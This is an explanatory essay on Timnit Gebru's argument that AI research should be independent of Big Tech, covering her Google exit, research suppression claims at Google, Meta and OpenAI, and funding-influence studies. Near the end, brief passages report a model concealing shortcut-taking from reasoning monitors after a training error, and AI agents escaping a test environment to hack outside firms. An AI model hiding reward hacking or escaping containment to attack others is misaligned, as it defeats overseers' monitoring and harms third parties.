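# Timnit Gebru's 2021 argument that AI research must be independent of Big Tech

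## The op-ed and the dispute at Google behind it

In December 2021, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published an op-ed in the Guardian arguing that artificial intelligence research cannot serve the public while a few large technology companies control it. By "Big Tech" she meant mainly Google, Facebook (now Meta) and Amazon, which both develop and sell AI. She had lost her job at Google a year earlier in a dispute over a research paper, and had launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) days before the op-ed appeared. She called for stronger protection for workers who speak up, antitrust action, and public funding for research independent of these companies.

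Gebru works in AI ethics, the study of how AI systems harm people and groups, for example through discrimination or loss of privacy. She made her name in the field while working at Microsoft, where she joined a research group in 2017. In February 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services, which included Microsoft's and IBM's, were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women, as Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a long article in Wired. Google hired Gebru in September 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team jointly with Margaret Mitchell. The team of about a dozen people did in-house research, which means they studied the risks of their own employer's products.

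### The paper

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, and Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. Bender had written nothing on the subject, so the two started a paper with one graduate student and four more people from Gebru's team.

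Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, surveyed problems that other researchers had already documented and ran no new experiments. They first cited an earlier study's estimate that one elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. They then turned to the training text. OpenAI had built the data for its model GPT-2 from links on the forum Reddit, two thirds of whose American users were men, and such collections had grown too large for anyone to check what was in them. They also worried that researchers were putting much effort into raising test scores without getting closer to machines that understand language.

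The title comes from their last concern. They argued that people habitually read meaning into fluent text, while a language model only strings words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning", as a parrot might. This account of what language models can do dates from 2020, when the best-known system was OpenAI's GPT-3. They advised developers to weigh environmental and financial costs before building a model, and to collect no more text than they could document. An academic who saw the submitted version told Simonite it was "middle of the road".

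### From the retraction order to the exit

Google requires staff to put a paper through an internal publication review before they submit it to a journal or conference. Gebru submitted the paper for review on 7 October and received approval the next day, according to Vice. She had also told Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, and the communications department what she was working on.

A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called Gebru into a video meeting at short notice and told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November. The objections were in a document that Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had orders to read aloud to her but not send. According to Gebru's notes, which Simonite used, the objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language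 models to avoid the pitfalls described. The document contained no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. Kacholia answered on the Monday by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn it or removed the names.

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process for later work. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to settle her team. The other email went to a mailing list for women in Google's AI division and their allies. Its text, in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, is mostly about diversity. Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about it because nobody in charge was accountable for the results, described the order to retract the paper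 as "silencing marginalized voices", and suggested seeking pressure from outside the company.

Google replied on the evening of 2 December. Kacholia rejected Gebru's conditions and wrote that "we are accepting your resignation", according to Gebru's tweets as quoted by Blavity. She added that the employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of Gebru's email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru first heard the news from one of her staff.

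### Two accounts of one week

Gebru says that Google fired her, and Google says that she resigned. The two sides agree on most of the underlying facts, which better fit the word "fired". According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, Gebru tweeted that, if Google would not meet her conditions, "I can work on a last date". This was a conditional offer to leave at a later date, but Google made her departure immediate and gave a reason unrelated to her offer. Bengio, her manager, knew of no resignation. Vice adds that California law treats a worker as fired when an employer cuts short the notice that the worker has offered.

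Gebru's later account, that she was fired for the paper, is less exact. Columbia Journalism Review noted that her first tweet that night gave her email to the list as the cause, and two weeks later she said she did not think the paper alone explained the outcome. The paper started the dispute, and Google cited the email to the list as its reason for ending it immediately.

Dean set out the company's case in a message to staff the next morning, which Platformer also printed. He had four complaints about the paper:

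- The team had shared it one day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks.
- It fell below Google's bar for publication because it passed over too much relevant research.
- On the environment in particular, it disregarded later work showing much greater efficiency.
- On bias, it left out recent methods for reducing the problem.

He added that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by the same people and that review often leads to changes or refusals. He also said that Gebru had demanded the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted.

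Google's refusal to name the reviewers was not unusual in itself, since journals also keep their reviewers anonymous. The complaint about energy was partly justified too. The 284 tonnes came from a search over many possible model designs, and by the same study's estimate, a single training run of BERT emitted less than a four-hundredth as much. Bender and colleagues did compare the energy used to train BERT to that of a flight across America, but they gave the larger figure first.

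The rest of Dean's case is weaker. Employees who protested against the dismissal checked Google's review records and found that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 percent after it, so late submissions were common. The paper had 128 references. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, based on the early draft, reported that the paper did refer to work on smaller and cheaper models and on measuring bias, but argued that these efforts had fallen short. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Academic reviewers then accepted the paper for a leading conference on fairness in computing. Gaps in citation normally lead to a revision, which Gebru had asked to discuss.

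Why Google acted as it did remains unclear. Many of Gebru's supporters believe that it was protecting a profitable technology, which is plausible but undocumented. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others described a turf war with rival Google teams that also worked on responsible AI. Google explained its secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their comments around the company. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper.

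By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed a petition calling the episode research censorship. Dean later said he was sorry that Google had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity". The company also told its researchers to expect more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial topics.

Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. According to Simonite, she had written a script to collect her own notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google locked her out in January, saying that her account had copied thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts (Fortune, 2021). When it dismissed her, it cited several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Axios, *Google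 fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell's lawyers said the firing followed her complaints about race and gender equity. Neither side named a piece of research as the cause, so her case is weaker evidence of censorship than Gebru's. Her dismissal still clearly affected in-house research, because the Ethical AI team had now lost both its leaders within twelve weeks.

The paper came out in March 2021 under four names, one of them the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". It includes a note that an employer had required some of its seven authors to remove their names. Bender (2022) named all seven in slides for *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

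### The argument of the op-ed

A year after her exit Gebru turned the experience into a general case. Laid out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Big Tech companies put growth before the prevention of harm, and they can silence employees who report the harm. Besides her own dismissal, Gebru pointed to Frances Haugen, who had just taken thousands of pages of internal Facebook documents to the authorities.
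2. The people who lead these companies also shape philanthropy, the elite universities and governments' agendas for AI research. A researcher who quits Google has not got away from them.
3. A researcher who lives on grants and criticises a funder endangers her colleagues' jobs along with her own. Employees have some legal protection, if not enough of it. Grantees have none.
4. Critics of harmful technology spend their days trying to prevent damage from what others build, and so never get the time or the money to build anything different.

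In her conclusion, Gebru puts labour protection and antitrust ahead of any rules written specifically for AI, an order that surprised some readers. She had recently made the same point to European lawmakers, telling them that curbing the companies' power was "the No. 1 thing" that would guard against unsafe AI, according to TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022). Gebru then calls for governments to fund independent research institutes with money the companies do not control.

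If a company can hold back papers it dislikes, the published record will favor the company even when its researchers are honest and every paper it releases is sound. Gebru's own case only partly supports this argument. Google could order its staff to take their names off the paper, but it could not stop publication, because two of the seven authors worked at a university and Gebru, after her dismissal, no longer had to follow company orders.

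Public funding is the more awkward part of her argument. If Big Tech's leaders already shape what governments want from AI research, government grants may reflect their preferences too. Gebru saw this difficulty, so she asked for an *independent* source of government funding, but her short op-ed did not explain what would keep it independent. She also did not want to replace one patron with another. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), twelve days after leaving Google, she said researchers needed more choices than the corporations or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

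The Guardian demanded in its headline that AI research be independent from big tech, but Gebru asked for less in the text. She said little there about company ethics teams and did not call for in-house research to end. In the earlier interview, she had explicitly said that the lesson of her dismissal was not that technology companies should have no AI ethics research. She wanted far more research outside the companies, and outside oversight of them, because she no longer believed in letting companies set and enforce their own rules. She also wanted labour and whistleblower protection for researchers who stayed inside. Without it, she feared they would end up doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work, covering for a company that had no intention of changing.

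Someone who shows that a company team has done honest and useful work has answered the op-ed's headline but not Gebru's argument. To answer her argument, they would have to show that such work stays honest and useful when it threatens the company's business, or that her remedies would not produce anything better.

### What "independent" can mean

Independence from a company can mean four separate things, and Gebru's argument moves between them.

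Researchers can depend on a company in four ways. The first is *employment*, since a company can discipline or dismiss its staff. Google's order applied to Mitchell but not to Bender, a tenured professor, who said the affair underlined the value of academic freedom. The second is *money*. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, did not work for Google in this period, but he had applied to it for a $60,000 grant, which he turned down in protest at its treatment of the team. The third is *access* to data and models. Even with tenure, Bender could not examine GPT-3's training data, because OpenAI had not opened it to outsiders. The fourth is *choice of questions*, or who decides what is worth studying.

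A researcher can have some of these and lack others. When Gebru worked on Gender Shades, Microsoft employed her and paid her salary, so she had neither of the first two. But she could choose a question that embarrassed her employer, and she gave her bosses little warning that Microsoft's product was in the study. She also had access to the services, because the companies were offering them to customers. Microsoft's managers could have made trouble for her. Instead, one product manager asked her some questions about the study, and the lab put the New York Times article about it on its homepage.

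## Can a company study the harms of its own products?

Gebru's first premise was that Big Tech companies put growth before preventing harm and can silence employees who report it. Her dismissal is a single case, but staff at Google, Meta and OpenAI have described similar problems. A company can suppress or soften a finding, forbid researchers from studying a question, or let them publish and then carry on as before. Outsiders can check whether a company acted on a published paper, but they rarely see early drafts, and there are no results to find from a study that was never run.

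### Softened and withheld findings

Google had long checked its scientists' papers for trade secrets and similar problems. In June 2020, according to three employees, it added a "sensitive topics" review. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, reports that Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain subjects, such as face analysis or software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. The dozens of listed topics also included China, Israel, religion, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and COVID-19. Bias in Google's own services was listed too, so the Ethical AI team was supposed to consult those teams before doing part of its job. Google's stated reason was that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical,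 reputational or legal issues.

Google officials also stepped in later on some projects. Reuters found three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. One was about recommendation systems, the software that chooses what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges."

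An editor might give that advice on its own, but the paper's claims also changed. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation, while the published paper said that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google products, and the final version credited no Google researchers. Reuters could not find out why.

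In another paper, the authors toned down a remark about mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to, according to one source. A third paper showed that language models can reproduce passages of their training text, including personal data and a page from a Harry Potter novel. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, and the authors removed a draft's explanation of how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

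Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who co-wrote the third paper, complained about the edits in a February 2021 email to hundreds of colleagues. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), also a Reuters story, company lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and delete references to Google's technology and the finding that the software leaked copyrighted text. Carlini called the edits "deeply insidious" and wrote that "this is very much Big Brother stepping in". Google replied that it had no objection to the topic and had only edited the paper thoroughly after finding legal terms used inaccurately. That may explain some of the changes, such as the removal of "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it does not explain the change from "concerns" to "considerations".

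All three papers were still published, and Carlini's showed that language models can leak personal data. But the published version left out the legal consequences and the link to Google's products, which a regulator or a customer would most want to know about.

Reports of outright withholding came later and concerned Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that absorbed Carlini's part of the company. In April 2025 seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely. Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy, since no company has to publish methods that its rivals can copy. But DeepMind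 also held back work that gave rivals nothing to copy, in which Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by November 2026 DeepMind employees in London were objecting to legally binding limits on what they could tell the public about AI.

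The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a Wired report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative economic findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. When Tom Cunningham, a data scientist, left the company, he wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less working as its advocacy arm. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, had already left, partly because the company reviewed publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on topics that mattered to him.

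Neither account identifies a study that OpenAI stopped. The reporting line is more telling, because the chief economist, who runs this research, reports to the head of global affairs, a former political adviser with a reputation for damage control. But OpenAI also brings outside economists onto the team part-time to "lead their own work", which gives them some choice of questions, though they still depend on the company for access.

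### Questions that staff may not ask

The most detailed account of a company forbidding research questions comes from Meta, though it concerns virtual reality (VR) headsets and social media more than AI. It is still relevant to Gebru's premise because Meta is one of the companies she had in mind and the conflict of interest is the same.

Cayce Savage led research at Meta on the safety of young people in VR until 2023. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, she said that in 2022 she became the first researcher Meta hired to study whether its VR software was safe for children. Meta had bought the headset maker Oculus eight years earlier. She said that children in VR regularly experienced bullying, sexual assault and requests for nude photographs, but she could not tell the senators what percentage did because Meta would not let her measure it. A company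 lawyer decided what she could study and checked that her reports would not create "risk" for Meta if they became public.

Savage also explained why a company might prefer not to know that young children use its products. American privacy law protects children under 13, and Meta's terms exclude them. If Meta acknowledged that these children were using its headsets, she said, it would have to remove those users and then report fewer active users to shareholders. Research that counts the children therefore creates a costly legal duty. A company that doesn't count them can also truthfully say that it has no record of them.

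Six current and former employees made similar allegations. A week after the hearing, a group of senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about documents they had received. According to the letter (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025), a "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Researchers could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. The whistleblowers also said that Meta had altered research findings and required staff to destroy data.

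SpaceDaily's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that Meta called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative" built on cherry-picked examples, and said it stood by its researchers' work. Nobody has tested the claims in full, but several employees made them and supplied documents. Savage also said that Meta tightened its control of research after Frances Haugen's 2021 leak, and told staff this was for their own protection. If so, the leak made later findings harder to produce.

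Researchers can also choose topics to avoid controversy. For her first publication at Google, Margaret Mitchell worked on software that detects smiles, partly because smiles have pleasant associations, according to Simonite. She still had rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to discuss race and gender.

### Findings that change nothing

Mitchell also met a milder response at Google. Colleagues seemed to value her advice, she told Simonite, "and then nothing happened". Product teams often had no engineers to spare for her team's safeguards, so she sometimes wrote the code herself. Google likewise went ahead with large language models, announcing two months after the Stochastic Parrots paper came out that they would play a larger part in its search engine.

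Staff at the newer AI companies now make a stronger version of this complaint. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Employees also accused management of putting the race to win above safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026).

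Such complaints are hard to judge from outside, because managers who reject a warning may have weighed it fairly. It is also unclear why OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised, while she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to CNN (2026).

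### The case for research inside companies

Carlini makes one of the best arguments for working inside a company. He left DeepMind in March 2025 because its leaders had made it too hard to publish. He had potential funders for a non-profit and had considered a university post, but he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that he expected the most impact from "being able to influence the design of frontier models (before they're deployed)". Outsiders usually get access to these models, the most capable of their time, only after release, when changing them is harder.

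*Core Views on AI Safety* (Anthropic, 2023) had made a similar argument, that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need such systems to study them. This applies best to AI safety research, which tries to keep highly capable AI from causing severe harm through misuse or unintended goals. It applies less well to much of AI ethics. For example, Gebru and Buolamwini needed only the public version of a service to show that it failed on Black women.

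Google's Ethical AI team got the company to change some of its products. When team members noticed that Gmail's suggested replies used "he" for an engineer, one of them spoke privately to an engineer on the project, and Google stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to public figures and to sell it only to media customers it had vetted. Microsoft and Amazon were selling far less restricted services at the time, so Google gave up possible revenue. This is good evidence that companies sometimes put preventing harm before growth. But the team's influence depended on managers' goodwill, and that influence did not protect either of the team's leaders.

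Carlini saw the same weakness in his own position. He admitted Anthropic had given him assurances that others might not get, and he advised, "Never trust a company completely."

Another defence is that review is quality control. Jeff Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, which is hard to reconcile with blanket censorship. At a staff meeting in February 2021, he said he wanted work on AI's environmental impact but objected to figures "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when better ones existed. His concern about accuracy was reasonable, but readers cannot tell a factual correction from a lawyer's change of tone when both happen in private. In April 2021, the founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed a modest remedy that would do little harm to honest reviewers. They said industry researchers should disclose who vetted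 their work and how.

Google also promised to reform. It put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of ten teams working on subjects such as racial bias and technology for disabled people. Dean conceded that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing", and Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, took on clarifying it. Google began testing a questionnaire to sort papers by risk, and said that most would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani told staff that they had to get comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

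These were sensible steps, but they did not settle the main question, which was whether the ethics team could critically examine the technologies Google uses in its own products. NDTV pointed out that Dean did not address this. Carlini's later experience suggests that the reform did not last. In 2025 he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the past several years, and that he had managed to publish his only by forcing them through.

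### Internal audits and public confessions

Gebru herself helped design a system for companies to check their own work. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, including Gebru and Mitchell, 2020) proposed that a company audit an AI system at each stage of development. The auditors would set the scope, map who was involved, collect documents, test the system and then decide whether the risks were acceptable. Insiders can find a fault before it harms anyone, which is an advantage over an outside audit.

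After Gebru's dismissal, the paper's lead author, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, told Simonite that "the true accountability needs to come from the outside". She said an insider can protect people only up to a limit. The two positions are compatible, because an internal audit can find a fault but cannot force managers to fix it or tell anyone. Outside accountability also needs qualified people, and Tech Policy Press notes that real enforcement is lacking if the only experts capable of auditing AI systems work for the companies. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, examines models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

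Companies now publish findings that embarrass them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) reports that during training, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the text in which a model reasons before answering. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The mistake had made bad behaviour harder to spot, and other developers can learn from it. The finding also supported Google's existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so publishing it did the company little harm.

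The disclosures of summer 2026 were more damaging. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, recounts that in July agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. OpenAI published a detailed account and called the episode a "warning shot". Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about an attack with outside victims, so Anthropic's response is better evidence of candour. It reviewed its own past test runs and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed. Slabe replies that these are only the incidents the public knows about.

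Companies also still choose when to disclose. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the expected model card, a document that describes how a system performs and where it fails. Mitchell and Gebru's team had invented the format at Google. The company told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

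### Anthropic as a test of self-governance

If any company can govern itself, Anthropic should be a promising candidate, because several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers left to found it in 2021 and it has long presented itself as the more responsible developer. But it needed money from the start. Olson reported in *Can a tiny AI group stand up to Google?* that by December 2021 Anthropic had raised $124 million from backers including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped lead employee protests at Google, told Olson that venture capital investors profit from hype about technology and so share the industry's interests.

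Anthropic tried to guard against that pressure through its corporate structure. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) reports that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share. Public shareholders therefore have little power to push the company towards quick profits, but outsiders have just as little power to push it towards caution. The company can also amend the trust's role.

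In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its makers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

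Even if that estimate is right, six weeks of security work may be worth having when dangerous capabilities arrive at nearly the same time. But the estimate shows how little one company's restraint can achieve while its competitors carry on. Some insiders want more. In September, an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation over concerns about the company and its competitors, according to Huamani of the Associated Press.

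Gebru criticized self-governance on 1 October, two days after Amodei and other executives joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that she accused technology leaders, including Amodei, of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws".

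This claim about motive is hard to prove, and a costly delay in training is an odd way to escape a lawsuit. Signing a voluntary standard does not cancel existing law either. Her objection to the method is stronger, because a company that writes its own rules can also rewrite them, and it decides for itself whether it has broken them. Anthropic's delay would not have satisfied her anyway, because she considers claims that AI threatens humanity's existence overblown and wants companies to answer for the faulty systems they already sell.

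## Does company money shape research outside the companies?

Gebru's second premise was that Big Tech's leaders also shape philanthropy, elite universities and governments' research agendas. Her third was that researchers who criticise a funder put their colleagues' jobs at risk. A company can change what researchers in a field learn just by choosing which professors to support, even though it cannot order a professor to retract a paper the way Google ordered its own staff to.

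### How sound papers can add up to a skewed picture

Suppose 100 researchers study the harms of social media. Fifty study how companies design their products, fifty study how users behave, and each writes one paper a year. A company then funds 20 of those who study users, which lets them write two papers a year each. The field now produces 120 papers a year instead of 100, and the share about design has fallen from 50 percent to about 42 percent.

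Every paper is sound, and nobody has changed topic or opinion. But a legislator who asks what causes the harm will now read more about careless users and less about the products, which are what a law could change.

Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017), used the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that company funding can bias a whole field "without corrupting any particular individual". This can happen when scientists use different methods and the field rewards merit. Funded researchers publish more, so they win better posts and more influence over what others study. Holman and Bruner also warned that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it carries further restrictions. In the example above, a public agency that gave its grants to the most productive researchers would pick the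 company's 20.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in heart medicine. Drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs against irregular heartbeats were safe, and many of those scientists became prominent. According to Zócalo Public Square, the researchers did more of the work they would have done anyway, and thousands of people died as a result.

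A company can also pay for good research into other causes of the harm its product does. In the 1970s and 1980s the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds put more than $45 million into studies of cancer and other diseases at universities such as Harvard and Yale. History News Network reports that the scientists looked at factors including genetics, stress and personality type. Such work can be valuable and still draw attention away from cigarettes. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that the company can add to this effect by publicising the findings it likes.

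### The comparison with Big Tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), the best-known attempt to apply this history to AI, appeared shortly before Gebru's op-ed. It compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, the tobacco industry promised in hundreds of newspapers to cooperate with public health experts. By 1986, the industry's research council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the lawyers who controlled the funding rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. At a trial in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

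Abdalla and Abdalla thought Mark Zuckerberg was similarly using research as proof of good conduct when he promised Congress that independent academics would study Facebook's effect on elections. They conceded that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because most people think technology has done more good than harm, and its harms are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. Litigation also produced documents that exposed the tobacco companies' motives. Nobody has comparable documents from Big Tech, so they did not claim that tech companies meant to distort research. They admitted choosing tobacco partly because it provokes a gut reaction, which may get readers' attention but isn't evidence about Google.

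They also counted financial ties among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received grants or awards directly from at least one of 14 technology companies. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 percent). When they added past jobs, internships and funding during graduate school, the share with ties rose to 84 percent of all professors and 97 percent (32 of 33) of the ethics group.

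In the last figure, an internship from decades ago counts the same as a current grant. The figure also leaves out 16 ethics researchers with incomplete records. If none of them had a tie, the share would be 65 percent. The companies do not seem to have singled out ethics for their grants, because 58 percent of AI professors in general also had direct funding. All four universities are elite, so the sample suits Gebru's premise but provides little evidence about other universities.

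### What researchers have measured in social media

Counting ties to companies does not show that the ties affect research. The best evidence on their effect comes from social media research. That field closely resembles AI research because the same companies own the products and the data, but the evidence does not measure AI research itself.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals. They counted a tie as disclosable if an author had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years that the journals' rules cover. They found such ties in 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent of the papers themselves showed any link to the companies. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared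 no competing interests, 42 percent had a disclosable tie.

The definition of a tie is broad, since a grant from Microsoft counts even if the paper is about Facebook. But the search probably missed many ties. When the team checked journal editors' CVs, public records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded them. About a third of the editors also had ties.

Company support was also highly concentrated. Only 21 percent of authors had a tie to a company, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of funding and collaboration. This pattern is consistent with industrial selection, but companies might also prefer to work with prominent scientists.

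The topics differed too. Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, while independent papers were more common in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from the product itself. As in the invented example, there was more research on users than on design. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers, though each drew about half as many academic citations. But the study found no such skew in mental health research, where Meta also has a lot to lose. The study could not establish whether money had changed researchers' choice of topic or had gone to people already working on those topics.

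### What researchers have measured in AI

Direct company grants support only a small part of academic AI. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) checked the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share with company funding rose from under 1 percent in 1998 to 11 percent in 2020, then slipped to 9 percent in 2022, the last year of data. Public agencies and non-profits funded about half of the papers published from 2018 to 2022. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding. But they cited almost as wide a range of fields and showed only a slight preference for citing other company-funded papers.

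Companies have a larger presence through their staff. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examines author affiliations on 58,687 papers about language technology, the field that produced today's chatbots. Nearly 28 percent had at least one author from a company, and by 2024 the share was more than one in three. Only about a tenth of those papers came entirely from companies, so most were joint work with academics. Bosten and Kleinberg counted every company affiliation as a conflict of interest and did not test whether these papers reached different conclusions or covered different topics.

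In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the topics of 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability, a broad category that included bias, made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. These results do not fit the simple claim that companies avoid uncomfortable subjects.

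The companies, however, concentrated on work done before release, such as training models to behave as intended and testing them. Universities did most of the research on bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on risks that matter once people are using a product, including medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These made up 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. Neither group did much of this work, which is more worrying than the small gap between them. Academics cannot easily study deployed systems when only the company can see what users ask and where the system fails.

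Strauss and colleagues attributed the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that puts catastrophic risk first. Those priorities can spread through citations, even without grants. The five companies published fewer than half as many papers as the six universities but received about 50 percent more citations.

The same influence may have contributed to the rise of AI safety research. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The number of AI safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of AI ethics papers (1,213). Silva and Oduro attribute the wider political shift from ethics to safety partly to "monetary influence".

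They did not record who funded any of the papers, so their data cannot show that company money caused the change in research. Another plausible explanation for the timing is ChatGPT, which made capable AI available to everyone, including researchers, just before safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Ethics papers almost quadrupled in number and held their share of all papers at roughly 5 to 7 percent, although by 2025 that share had slipped to 4.2 percent at the technical conferences. If companies were shifting support from ethics to safety, the decline in ethics research would probably be clearer.

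### Is a tie a bias?

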